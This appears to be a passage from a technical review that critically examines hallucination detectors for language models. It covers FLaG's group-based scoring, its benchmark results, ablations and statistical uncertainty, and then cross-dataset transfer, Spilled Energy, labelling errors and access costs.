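Each of FLaG's 64 groups has a prototype, a learned vector of the same size as $r$. FLaG computes the cosine similarity $\alpha_g$ between $r$ and each prototype and turns the similarities into weights that sum to one:

$$\pi_g=\frac{e^{\alpha_g/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{64}e^{\alpha_j/\tau}}$$

The experiments set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.1. At that value, small differences in similarity matter, but one group doesn't usually take all the weight. For example, if one prototype's similarity is 0.3 higher than that of the other 63, which all tie, its group gets 24% of the weight. The weights should start out almost even, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. So any sorting has to develop during training, and the paper doesn't report how concentrated the weights become.

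An appendix shows that these weights optimally balance favouring similar prototypes against spreading the weight widely. All softmax weights do this, so the result does not show that these weights are the probabilities of different causes of error. Correct and wrong answers also go through the same groups, so a group is a region of the evidence space rather than a category of mistake.

Every group has its own linear formula for how truthful the answer looks:

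$$s_g=w_g^{\top}r+b_g$$

The same evidence can therefore count differently in different answers. Suppose one component of $r$ rises when the answer contains an improbable token. If one group multiplies that component by −2 and another by −0.1, the token counts heavily against answers close to the first group's prototype and hardly at all against answers close to the second's.

The final score combines the groups by the log-marginal rule, whose theoretical basis is the likelihood-ratio result discussed earlier:

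$$s=\log\sum_{g=1}^{64}\pi_g\,e^{s_g}$$

### One favourable group can outweigh a larger unfavourable one

Take a version with two groups, and an answer whose similarity is 0.6 to the first prototype and 0.5 to the second. The weights are about 0.731 and 0.269. If the first group scores the answer at −1 and the second at 2, the final score is

$$s=\log\left(0.731\,e^{-1}+0.269\,e^{2}\right)\approx 0.81$$

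This is above FLaG's threshold of zero, so the answer passes as truthful. A weighted average of the two scores would be −0.19, and the answer would fail. The second group has 27% of the weight, but the exponential makes its term 88% of the sum.

A high score from a small group can clear a suspicious answer, but a low score from it cannot outweigh a high score from a larger group. If the larger group scores an answer at 1 and the smaller one at −2, the final score is 0.70. Even a score of minus one million from the smaller group would lower it only to 0.69. The simple combination discussed earlier has the opposite bias, because it flags an answer when any detector raises an alarm.

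This matters for entrenched errors. If high token probability counts as good evidence in some groups, a confident wrong answer needs only a modest weight in one of them to pass. An answer that scores −1 in every other group could still pass if it scored above about 4.2 in a group with 1% of the weight. Training can reduce this risk by adjusting the prototypes and scoring formulas together, but the combining rule does not prevent it.

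The theory does not determine which way the bias should go. The equivalent second form of the optimal statistic averages $e^{-s_g}$ and flips the sign of the result. The two forms agree only because each has its own group weights, and FLaG's weights are not tied to either form. With the weights and scores from the first example, the second form gives −0.70 instead of 0.81. Using the first form is therefore a design choice that experiments have to justify.

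### Training on pairs of answers

FLaG learns from pairs made up of one truthful answer and one hallucinated answer. For each pair, training minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s^{+}-s^{-})}\right)$$

where $s^{+}$ is the truthful answer's score and $s^{-}$ the other's. If the truthful answer scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Since AUROC depends on the order of such pairs, FLaG trains on a smooth version of the measure used to grade it. An appendix shows that the ideal scores under this loss rank answers by their probability of being truthful.

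The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every $b_g$ would raise every final score by 5 and push many answers across the zero threshold without changing the loss, so zero has no special meaning in the objective. The paper also lists a threshold of 0.5 in its settings, which may refer to the score after conversion to a probability. The choice of threshold doesn't affect AUROC, but anyone using FLaG to flag answers would need labelled data to choose one.

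An optional second stage uses unlabelled answers. After 20 passes through the labelled data, FLaG selects each group's 32 highest-weighted unlabelled answers. It ranks them by the group's own score and keeps the top and bottom six (about 20% each). Training then pushes the final scores of the top six above those of the bottom six. This stage changes only the groups' scoring formulas, and its loss counts a twentieth as much as the labelled loss, which limits the damage from wrong rankings.

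The second stage makes the final score agree more closely with rankings the groups have already learned, including any mistakes in them, so it adds no independent information about which answers are correct. The selection also seems looser than "high routing confidence" suggests. FLaG selects answers within each batch. If these batches contain 128 answers, as they do in the first stage, each group gets a quarter of the batch, and the average answer goes to 16 of the 64 groups.

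### Results against 17 other methods

Ye and colleagues tested FLaG on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA and TyDiQA-GP. For each dataset, they kept a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, and trained on the rest. They compared FLaG with the eight training-free scores described earlier and nine trained detectors. A larger language model labelled the answers as truthful or hallucinated.

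| Dataset | Model | FLaG | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 0.758 | 0.717 (SAPLMA) |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 0.730 | 0.719 (SAPLMA) |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.795 | 0.794 (semantic entropy) |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.768 | 0.751 (EarlyDetec, a trained classifier) |
| CoQA | Llama | 0.753 | 0.790 (lexical similarity) |
| CoQA | Qwen | 0.726 | 0.744 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| TyDiQA-GP | Llama | 0.744 | 0.746 (EigenScore) |
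| TyDiQA-GP | Qwen | 0.721 | 0.715 (linear probe) |

FLaG's mean AUROC is 0.763 on Llama and 0.736 on Qwen. The next-best method on both is SAPLMA, a neural network that classifies answers from a single hidden state. FLaG leads it by 0.030 on Llama and, according to the paper, by 0.036 on Qwen. However, the paper prints SAPLMA's Qwen average as 0.700, while its four Qwen results average 0.695, which would make FLaG's lead 0.041.

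FLaG loses in three of the eight cases, although the paper calls these gains consistent across datasets. Each time, it loses to a score that compares ten sampled answers. The largest loss is on CoQA with Llama, where lexical similarity leads by 0.037. Adding this kind of comparison to FLaG seems an obvious next step, but it would remove the advantage of needing only one answer.

Picking the best of the 17 other methods for each dataset after seeing the test results would give an average of 0.762 on Llama and 0.732 on Qwen. FLaG matches or slightly exceeds both averages with one design. But it is trained separately for each dataset, so it can learn to rely on different signals for TriviaQA and CoQA without using groups at all. Evidence that the groups help therefore has to come from results within a dataset.

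FLaG averages 0.724 and 0.702 with labels for only 20% of the training answers, plus the unlabelled stage. On Llama, the only other method that does better is SAPLMA, which has all the labels. The main results do not include a version trained on the same 20% without the unlabelled answers, so they don't show how much using them contributes. Ye and colleagues interpret the improvement with full labels as mainly due to better sorting into groups. The scores alone cannot show that, since more labels would help almost any classifier.

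The result for one competing method, TSV, looks too low. TSV, from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* by Park, Du and colleagues (2025), adds a learned vector to the hidden states at one layer to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones. Ye and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.639 and 0.580 for it on TruthfulQA. Park and colleagues got 0.751 and 0.872 with closely related Llama and Qwen models, also using labels from a language model.

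Different models and labels could explain some of that gap. But both papers also test four other methods on this dataset, and those results differ by at most 0.073, compared with 0.112 and 0.292 for TSV. Haobo Wang co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with TSV probably isn't the reason. TSV is sensitive to the layer and the strength of the added vector, and settings that suited the original models may not have suited these. If TSV performed as well here as in its own paper, it would roughly match FLaG on TruthfulQA with Llama and easily beat it with Qwen.

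### How much of the lead could be chance

Ye and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 and reported no error bars. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, suggests that computational chemists may omit error bars because rerunning a program gives the same number. Fixing the seed also makes results repeatable, but a different set of test questions would still give a different AUROC.

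The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how much an AUROC of $A$ would vary between test sets with $n_1$ wrong answers and $n_0$ correct ones:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}$$

where $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. Medical researchers use it to check whether a study has enough patients. In *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, for example, it gives a standard error of 0.047 for an expected AUROC of 0.75 with 193 patients.

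A quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions is about 204. If half of the model's answers to these are wrong, FLaG's AUROC of 0.758 has a standard error of about 0.034 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.82. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) estimates the standard error with a rougher, more cautious rule, $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of answers in the smaller class, which gives 0.05 here.

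Comparing two detectors on the same questions is more precise than these intervals suggest, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. If the two scores' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.034. FLaG's lead of 0.041 over SAPLMA on TruthfulQA with Llama would then be 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The average lead is more secure. The other datasets are larger, and if Ye and colleagues used the same versions as Du and colleagues, their standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.016. Under the same assumptions, the average lead of 0.030 on Llama is about three standard errors. That calculation accounts for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in training. Park and colleagues trained TSV with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.009. FLaG could vary more, since it has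 millions of trainable parameters and TSV has about 4,000.

Sample size is a bigger problem for the robustness tests. Ye and colleagues report that FLaG's AUROC on TruthfulQA with Llama stays level or rises as answers get longer, and falls gradually at higher sampling temperatures. But if they divided the 204 test answers into four equal groups by length, each group's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.07, making a trend across the groups hard to distinguish from noise.

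### What the ablations show about groups

Ye and colleagues removed parts of FLaG one at a time, using Llama. The last two rows of the table show separate detectors from the main comparison.

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLaG | 0.758 | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| Plain average instead of log-marginal rule | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.744 |
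| One group instead of 64 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.726 |
| No token statistics | 0.712 | 0.748 | 0.726 | 0.690 | 0.719 |
| No hidden-state summaries | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.643 | 0.631 | 0.661 |
| Last token's hidden state only | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| SAPLMA | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.733 | 0.690 | 0.732 |
| Linear probe | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

Hidden states contribute the most, but adding the seven token statistics improves the result by 0.043, which is good evidence for combining the two signals. The token statistics are also fairly useful alone, averaging 0.661 with 64 groups, compared with 0.627 for perplexity.

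Using one group instead of 64 lowers the mean by 0.036. Restoring the groups and combining their scores with a plain weighted average recovers about half of that loss, and replacing that average with the log-marginal rule recovers the rest. Both steps help on all four datasets, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single result.

The comparison between 64 groups and one does not isolate the benefit of modeling different causes of hallucination, which Ye and colleagues conclude is important. With one group, every answer gets a weight of 1 and the final score is $w^{\top}r+b$, so FLaG becomes an ordinary neural-network classifier. Using 64 groups instead adds about 516,000 trainable numbers and lets the score depend on the evidence in more complicated ways. Even if all the weights were fixed at 1/64, so that no answer was sorted, the log-marginal rule would still turn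 64 linear formulas into a curved one. A more flexible classifier might do better even if every error had the same cause.

Separating the two explanations would require training an ordinary network with the same evidence vector, loss and number of trainable parameters. The existing baselines don't provide this control. SAPLMA uses less evidence, and the version Park and colleagues describe, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, has about 1.1 million parameters on a model of this size. FLaG has at least 4.7 million, not counting its first two layers. With only about 500 training answers on TruthfulQA, the extra parameters don't necessarily help, which is a reason to run the comparison.

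The one-group version is also a suspiciously weak baseline. It averages 0.726 with three hidden-state vectors and seven token statistics, while SAPLMA averages 0.732 with one hidden state. Ye and colleagues chose FLaG's settings by searching on the validation set, but they don't say whether they repeated the search for the reduced versions. A learning rate that works well for 64 groups may not work well for one, so a better-tuned ordinary classifier with all the evidence might close some of the gap.

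Performance rose as the number of groups increased from a small value, then fell slightly at 128. Ye and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of data, which is plausible. If the TruthfulQA training answers were split evenly, each group would have about eight with 64 groups and four with 128. But an ordinary classifier can also improve and then get worse as it grows, so this result, too, is only limited evidence that there are dozens of kinds of hallucination.

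### The last-token result does not fit

The version of FLaG that uses only the last token's hidden state averages 0.550, barely better than guessing. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that such a simple input is not enough for reliable detection. But their own linear probe averages 0.713, and on TruthfulQA it scores 0.707 to the ablated FLaG's 0.551. If the probe uses the same hidden state, these results are hard to reconcile. The ablated FLaG still has 64 groups, each with a trained linear formula, so it should be able to at least roughly match a linear probe.

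The paper does not explain what input the linear probe uses, so the probe may use a different token or layer from the ablation. The appendix on baselines has no entry for the probe, and the citation for it is a 2007 paper about linear probing in hash tables, an unrelated technique for storing data.

The last token probably carries more information than this result suggests. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled last-token states from Llama 2 and got 0.810 on TruthfulQA, though they labelled answers by similarity to a reference. The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain the low score either, because Chauhan's linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B reached 0.74 on TriviaQA, where this version of FLaG scored 0.570.

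Park and colleagues got results as low as these, between 0.508 and 0.541, from last-token states at the final layer, but they compared each state with two class averages and trained no classifier on the states. Something similar could have happened in the FLaG ablation if training failed and only the similarities to prototypes had much effect. Whatever the cause, this row is poor evidence against last-token probes. The 0.213 drop from removing both kinds of evidence is therefore much weaker support for FLaG's inputs than it looks. Full FLaG beats the linear probe by 0.050.

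### What the groups mean

To find out what the groups represented, Ye and colleagues assigned each TruthfulQA answer to its "most activated" group. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, summarise the main error patterns in each group's questions and answers. The paper shows word clouds of the summaries for the top four groups. Some mainly contain terms related to invented facts, such as pseudo-history, outdated knowledge and mistaken entities. Others mainly contain terms related to contradictions, ignored constraints, or popular falsehoods repeated to please the user.

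Ye and colleagues conclude that FLaG sorts answers by meaningful causes of error, not by superficial similarities. The word clouds only weakly support this. A language model asked for error patterns will probably find some in almost any set of TruthfulQA answers, because the dataset consists of questions that invite false beliefs. Giving Gemini random groups of the same size would show how distinctive the summaries are, but the paper reports no such control and shows only four of the 64 groups.

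FLaG's groups might reflect the subject of the question rather than the reason an answer is wrong. Hidden states carry a lot of information about topic, and questions about history would naturally produce summaries that mention pseudo-history. Sorting by topic could still help detection if, for example, token probabilities were more reliable for history than for law.

It is also unclear what "most activated" means. The paper says the assignment follows the "group-wise scores", a term it uses elsewhere for $s_g$, the truthfulness score within each group. If it means $s_g$ here too, each answer went to the group where its truthfulness score was highest, which may not be the group with the most similar prototype. The word clouds would then mostly show how the scoring formulas differ rather than how answers are sorted.

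Labelled error types would allow a proper test of whether FLaG's groups reflect the causes of errors. Simhi and colleagues, for example, separate errors on questions a model can answer from errors on questions it can't. If the groups reflect causes, an answer's group weights should predict that label on new questions better than the question's topic does. Retraining FLaG with another seed should also produce broadly the same groups. Ye and colleagues report neither test.

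## Whether detectors hold up on new questions and models

FLaG outperformed other trained detectors in tests where the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Few users have labelled answers to the questions they care about, so results on new data better indicate how useful a detector is. They also help show whether a detector has learned signs of error or only patterns specific to one dataset.

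### When the dataset gives the answer away

RAGTruth shows how easily a detector can learn patterns specific to one dataset. Its responses cover three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, therefore built a detector that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP, which measures attention and changes inside the network.

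ReDeEP did much worse within a single task, where recognizing the task doesn't help. One version scored 0.732 overall, but 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. The overall score is higher than all three because it also compares wrong business descriptions with correct answers and summaries. A linear probe could identify the business task perfectly from the last layer's hidden states, so any detector trained on those states could use the task as a shortcut.

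Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. A logistic regression on hidden states fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and SAPLMA fell from 0.749 to 0.552. Training the logistic regression only on RAGTruth's question-answering responses removes the task shortcut, but the regression still scored 0.509 on SQuAD.

This test was demanding because the labels changed meaning along with the questions. RAGTruth's annotators looked for unsupported statements in whole responses, while a language model labelled SQuAD answers by comparing them with references. The researchers also used the layer that performed best on all of RAGTruth, which may favour layers that reveal the task. At that layer, a logistic regression trained and tested on the same task scored only 0.556 to 0.601, so the probes had little useful signal to transfer.

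### Why other tests look better

Ye and colleagues report much better transfer for FLaG. They trained it on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the others, and its AUROC typically stayed close to the same-dataset result. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found good transfer with a small network that reads a middle layer's hidden states. However, in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) found large drops in performance when they tested the exact-answer probes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* on nine datasets.

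| Study | Test datasets | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Four sets of questions, two with passages | 0.72–0.80 | Typically close to the same-dataset result |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Four sets of questions without passages | 0.87–0.94, best layers | Mostly 0.75–0.93, one fixed layer |
| Minut and colleagues, Llama 3 Instruct | Nine sets, including mathematics and film reviews | 0.86 on average | 0.61 on average |
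| Dubanowska and colleagues, logistic regression | RAGTruth, then SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much the test questions differed from those the detectors were trained on. Three of the nine datasets that Minut and colleagues used (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) contain factual questions. Probes trained on one of these three and tested on another scored 0.69 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.725. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored only 0.55 on Winogrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, and 0.56 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. But similarity doesn't explain every result, since the TriviaQA probe scored 0.83 on mathematics, while a mathematics probe scored 0.58 on TriviaQA.

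FLaG also starts from a lower score, averaging 0.763 on Llama when the dataset stays the same, while the probes average 0.83 on the three factual datasets. FLaG could therefore lose less when the dataset changes and still end up at about the same level as the probes.

Part of a detector's success on new datasets may come from recognising difficult questions. Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained a version of their detector that reads only the question, and it mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on new datasets. This version would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question identical scores. It can still do well if, for example, questions with obscure names tend to get wrong answers in every trivia dataset, but it can't detect when a model gets an easy question wrong.

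The correctness labels may also be unreliable. Bhatnagar and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge, reported that Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Chauhan, using word matching, measured 80.4% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The judge may have accepted too many answers, or Bhatnagar and colleagues may have sampled easier questions.

### Moving a detector to another model

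Ye and colleagues also trained FLaG on one model and tested it on another, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen. AUROC stayed above 0.72 in every test and often exceeded 0.80 when they trained on a base model and tested on an instruction-tuned one. This is surprising because FLaG never reached 0.80 in the main comparison, where they trained and tested it on the same model. The two experiments may therefore differ in more than the choice of model.

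A detector could plausibly transfer from a base model to its tuned version, since tuning starts from the same weights and may leave the hidden states broadly similar. Transfer between model families is harder to explain. Llama-3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, so a detector built for one cannot take the other's as input without some conversion. If researchers fit that conversion on labelled answers from the new model, they are partly retraining the detector.

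Two models whose hidden states are the same size may still use the dimensions differently. *Grounding Probes* gives this as a reason to expect that a probe trained on one observer model will fail on another, but does not test this. FLaG's token statistics, such as the mean log-probability, do have the same meaning in every model and may account for some of the transfer.

Itkin trained the RAGTruth word detector, which reads only text, on responses from five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. AUROC fell by a relative 3.8% on average. This is good evidence that the detector transfers between models, but the tasks and annotation rules stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that it transfers to new kinds of text.

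### Earlier hopes for a general truth signal

The idea that hidden states contain a general sign of truth is older than these detectors. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) traces it through three influential papers. Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks, without using labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Li and colleagues changed hidden states along such directions to make a model's answers more truthful.

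Dubanowska and colleagues describe later work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which adding negation to the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. CCS has a related weakness, because a direction that only separates sentences with negation from those without it can satisfy the method's consistency requirement.

Bürger and colleagues found a truth direction that also works for negated statements. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, Bürger's method averaged 0.699 on Llama and 0.695 on Qwen, against 0.588 and 0.516 for CCS. Handling negation therefore improved detection, but the method still missed many errors. Chauhan found that transfer from TriviaQA to unanswerable questions failed, but this is weaker evidence against a general signal because the test changed what the labels meant.

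### Spilled Energy, a single score without training

Minut and colleagues make a strong case for a single score. Spilled Energy compares two numbers from neighbouring steps of text generation. One is the logit of the token that the system chose. The other comes from the logits for the next token, combined by exponentiating them, adding them up and taking the logarithm:

$$\Delta E_i=z_i[x_i]-\log\sum_k e^{z_{i+1}[k]}$$

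Here $z_i$ contains the logits used to choose token $x_i$, and $z_{i+1}$ those for the next token. If the chosen token has a logit of 12 and the next step's combined value is 15, the spilled energy is −3. Minut and colleagues interpret both numbers as measures of the energy of the same text, where low energy means high probability. Under that interpretation, the difference should be zero, and a higher value suggests an error.

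Neither the network's design nor its training loss forces the two numbers to match, as the Spilled Energy paper acknowledges. In the example, adding 5 to every logit at the next step would change the spilled energy from −3 to −8 without changing any probability. *Semantic Energy* (2025) similarly notes that the usual training loss doesn't fix the scale of the logits used in its own score, so they are not strictly energies. The theory gives a reason to try Spilled Energy, but experiments have to show whether it works.

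For answers of several tokens, the method takes the lowest value among the tokens that contain the exact answer. These are the AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models:

| Dataset | Task | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with context | Questions with supporting text | 0.930 | 0.975 |
| Movies | Film facts | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.871 | 0.918 |
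| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts | 0.860 | 0.911 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.740 | 0.960 |
| Math | Mathematics problems | 0.656 | 0.666 |
| Winobias | Pronouns and gender stereotypes | 0.607 | 0.507 |
| Winogrande | Pronouns and common sense | 0.551 | 0.490 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.477 | 0.598 |
| Mean | | 0.732 | 0.775 |

The probes average 0.642 and 0.656, even with tests on their own training datasets included. One fixed formula therefore transfers well across factual questions, which is evidence that detection does not always need several signals or learned groups. On TriviaQA, Spilled Energy's 0.871 is also above FLaG's 0.795 with a Llama 3 model, although the two studies selected and labelled answers differently.

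But the averages include near-chance results on pronoun and sentiment tasks. Slides by Minut and colleagues define hallucination as any error, including bias and failures of common sense, so these tasks are within the method's intended scope. The results also combine all wrong answers within a dataset, so they don't show how well the score detects entrenched errors.

Marginal energy, a related score, is even less consistent. It is the negative of the combined logit value at a single step. With Llama 3 Instruct, one version had an AUROC of 0.856 on film reviews but 0.271 on mathematics. High values indicated errors on film reviews and correct answers on mathematics, so no fixed rule for interpreting them would work on both.

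The comparison with ordinary logits also depends on how the method combines token scores. In the main results, the logit baseline uses only the maximum over the answer's tokens, which averages 0.569 on the base Llama model. In an appendix, using the minimum instead raises the average to 0.726, higher than Spilled Energy's 0.687.

Choosing the minimum may also have set the direction of the score. A film-review label is probably one token, so its minimum and maximum should be equal and give the same AUROC. For Spilled Energy on Llama 3 Instruct, they instead give 0.477 and 0.523. These add up to exactly 1, as they would if one version reversed the sign. The method needs no training, but it still involved some tuning, because Minut and colleagues compared the versions on the same benchmarks they used for their results.

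### The need to find the answer first

Spilled Energy depends heavily on finding the exact answer tokens. Minut and colleagues report that this step raised its average AUROC by 24%. Without it, the AUROC over the whole response was about 0.49, no better than guessing, if they mean percentage points, or about 0.59 if they mean a relative increase. Spilled Energy often rises at punctuation and at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are reasonable, so most of a response adds noise.

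For tasks with fixed labels, the researchers found the answer by matching text. For open questions, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct extract it, allowed up to five attempts to get an exact part of the response, and excluded the response if all of them failed. On the six datasets with reported success rates, the process worked for 87% to 94% of responses from Mistral Instruct. The remaining 6% to 13% may include evasive or confused replies, which a working detector would still have to handle.

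Long text is a bigger problem. A biography, for example, contains many claims and has no single exact answer, so a user would have to find and score each claim separately.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) present another way to avoid repeated generation. Their Calibrated Entropy Score compares the mean and maximum token entropy of one response with a reference distribution, then combines the results. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample several answers. This weakens the case for generating extra samples on questions of this kind, though it doesn't prove the methods are equally good.

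### Incorrect labels and answer length

Every AUROC also depends on whether the answers labeled wrong are actually wrong. Ye and colleagues had people check 100 labels. Their language-model judge agreed with the human labels on 99, while BLEURT, a trained measure of how similar two texts are, agreed on 65. Even with only 100 answers, the gap is clear, since the 95% intervals are about 95% to nearly 100% for the judge and 55% to 74% for BLEURT.

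Label errors can make a good detector look poor. Suppose half the answers are wrong and a share $\rho$ of the labels is flipped at random. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will then appear to have

$$0.5+(1-2\rho)(A-0.5)$$

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.59 when 35% of the labels are flipped, and 0.79 when 1% are. Researchers who use different labelling methods can therefore report very different results for the same detector.

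Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, and those related to answer length can inflate a detector's measured performance. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, so the ROUGE-L overlap is 0.2, and a threshold of 0.3 would mark this correct answer as wrong. A score that adds up uncertainty over tokens also tends to be high for long answers. The score and the label would then agree because of the answer's length, regardless of whether it is true. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Santilli and colleagues on this problem.

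Ye and colleagues avoid much of this by using a language-model judge, but FLaG takes answer length as an input. Length may be useful evidence if a model tends to give longer answers when it lacks a fact. But it may also reflect how one dataset's questions are worded, which could make the detector less accurate on other datasets. Reporting the AUROC of length alone would show how much a detector could gain from it, much as the business-description rule does for RAGTruth.

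### What the test sets leave out

Artificial errors can make detection look nearly perfect. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on a test with pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin". But the researchers supplied the false answers, and a model that has learned the capital will assign "Berlin" a low probability. An error the model generates itself may produce quite different internal activations.

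Testing on short factual questions raises a milder version of the same problem. These questions are easy to grade and usually have one exact answer, so they suit methods such as Spilled Energy. All four of FLaG's datasets contain questions and answers, so we can't tell from its good transfer how well it would work on summaries, long reports or code.

Using a separate test set from the same source doesn't remove this limitation. *Grounding Probes* acknowledges that the same annotation rules produced its training and test labels. Its probes could therefore be learning those rules instead of whether the source text supports a statement. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection benchmarks, warns against comparing scores across datasets that define errors differently or mark them at different levels of detail.

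### Access, cost and newer models

Probes and FLaG need hidden states, which companies usually keep private for their commercial models. An observer model is one way around this. According to *Grounding Probes*, switching to another observer takes less than an hour on an A100 graphics processor, plus a search for a suitable layer if the new model's design is unfamiliar. Spilled Energy and the Calibrated Entropy Score need only logits, but not every provider makes those available either.

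Methods that compare samples can work with text alone, but they need more computing. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one, and there would be 45 pairs to compare. By contrast, Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that their probe adds less than 0.1% of the computing needed to generate one token. The version that uses only the question can also send difficult questions to a stronger model before the first model finishes its answer.

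Most of the evidence on hidden states comes from fairly small models. FLaG's tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used models with 1.1 to 7 billion. *PARALLAX* (2026) extends such tests to a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that their method worked better with larger models, but tested only up to 32 billion parameters.

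Tests on commercial models often use GPT-4o or models of about the same age. Pawar and colleagues more recently tested GPT-5.4, but they used samples and token probabilities, not hidden states. One of their scores worked much better on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4.1-mini, so results from older models may not carry over to newer ones.
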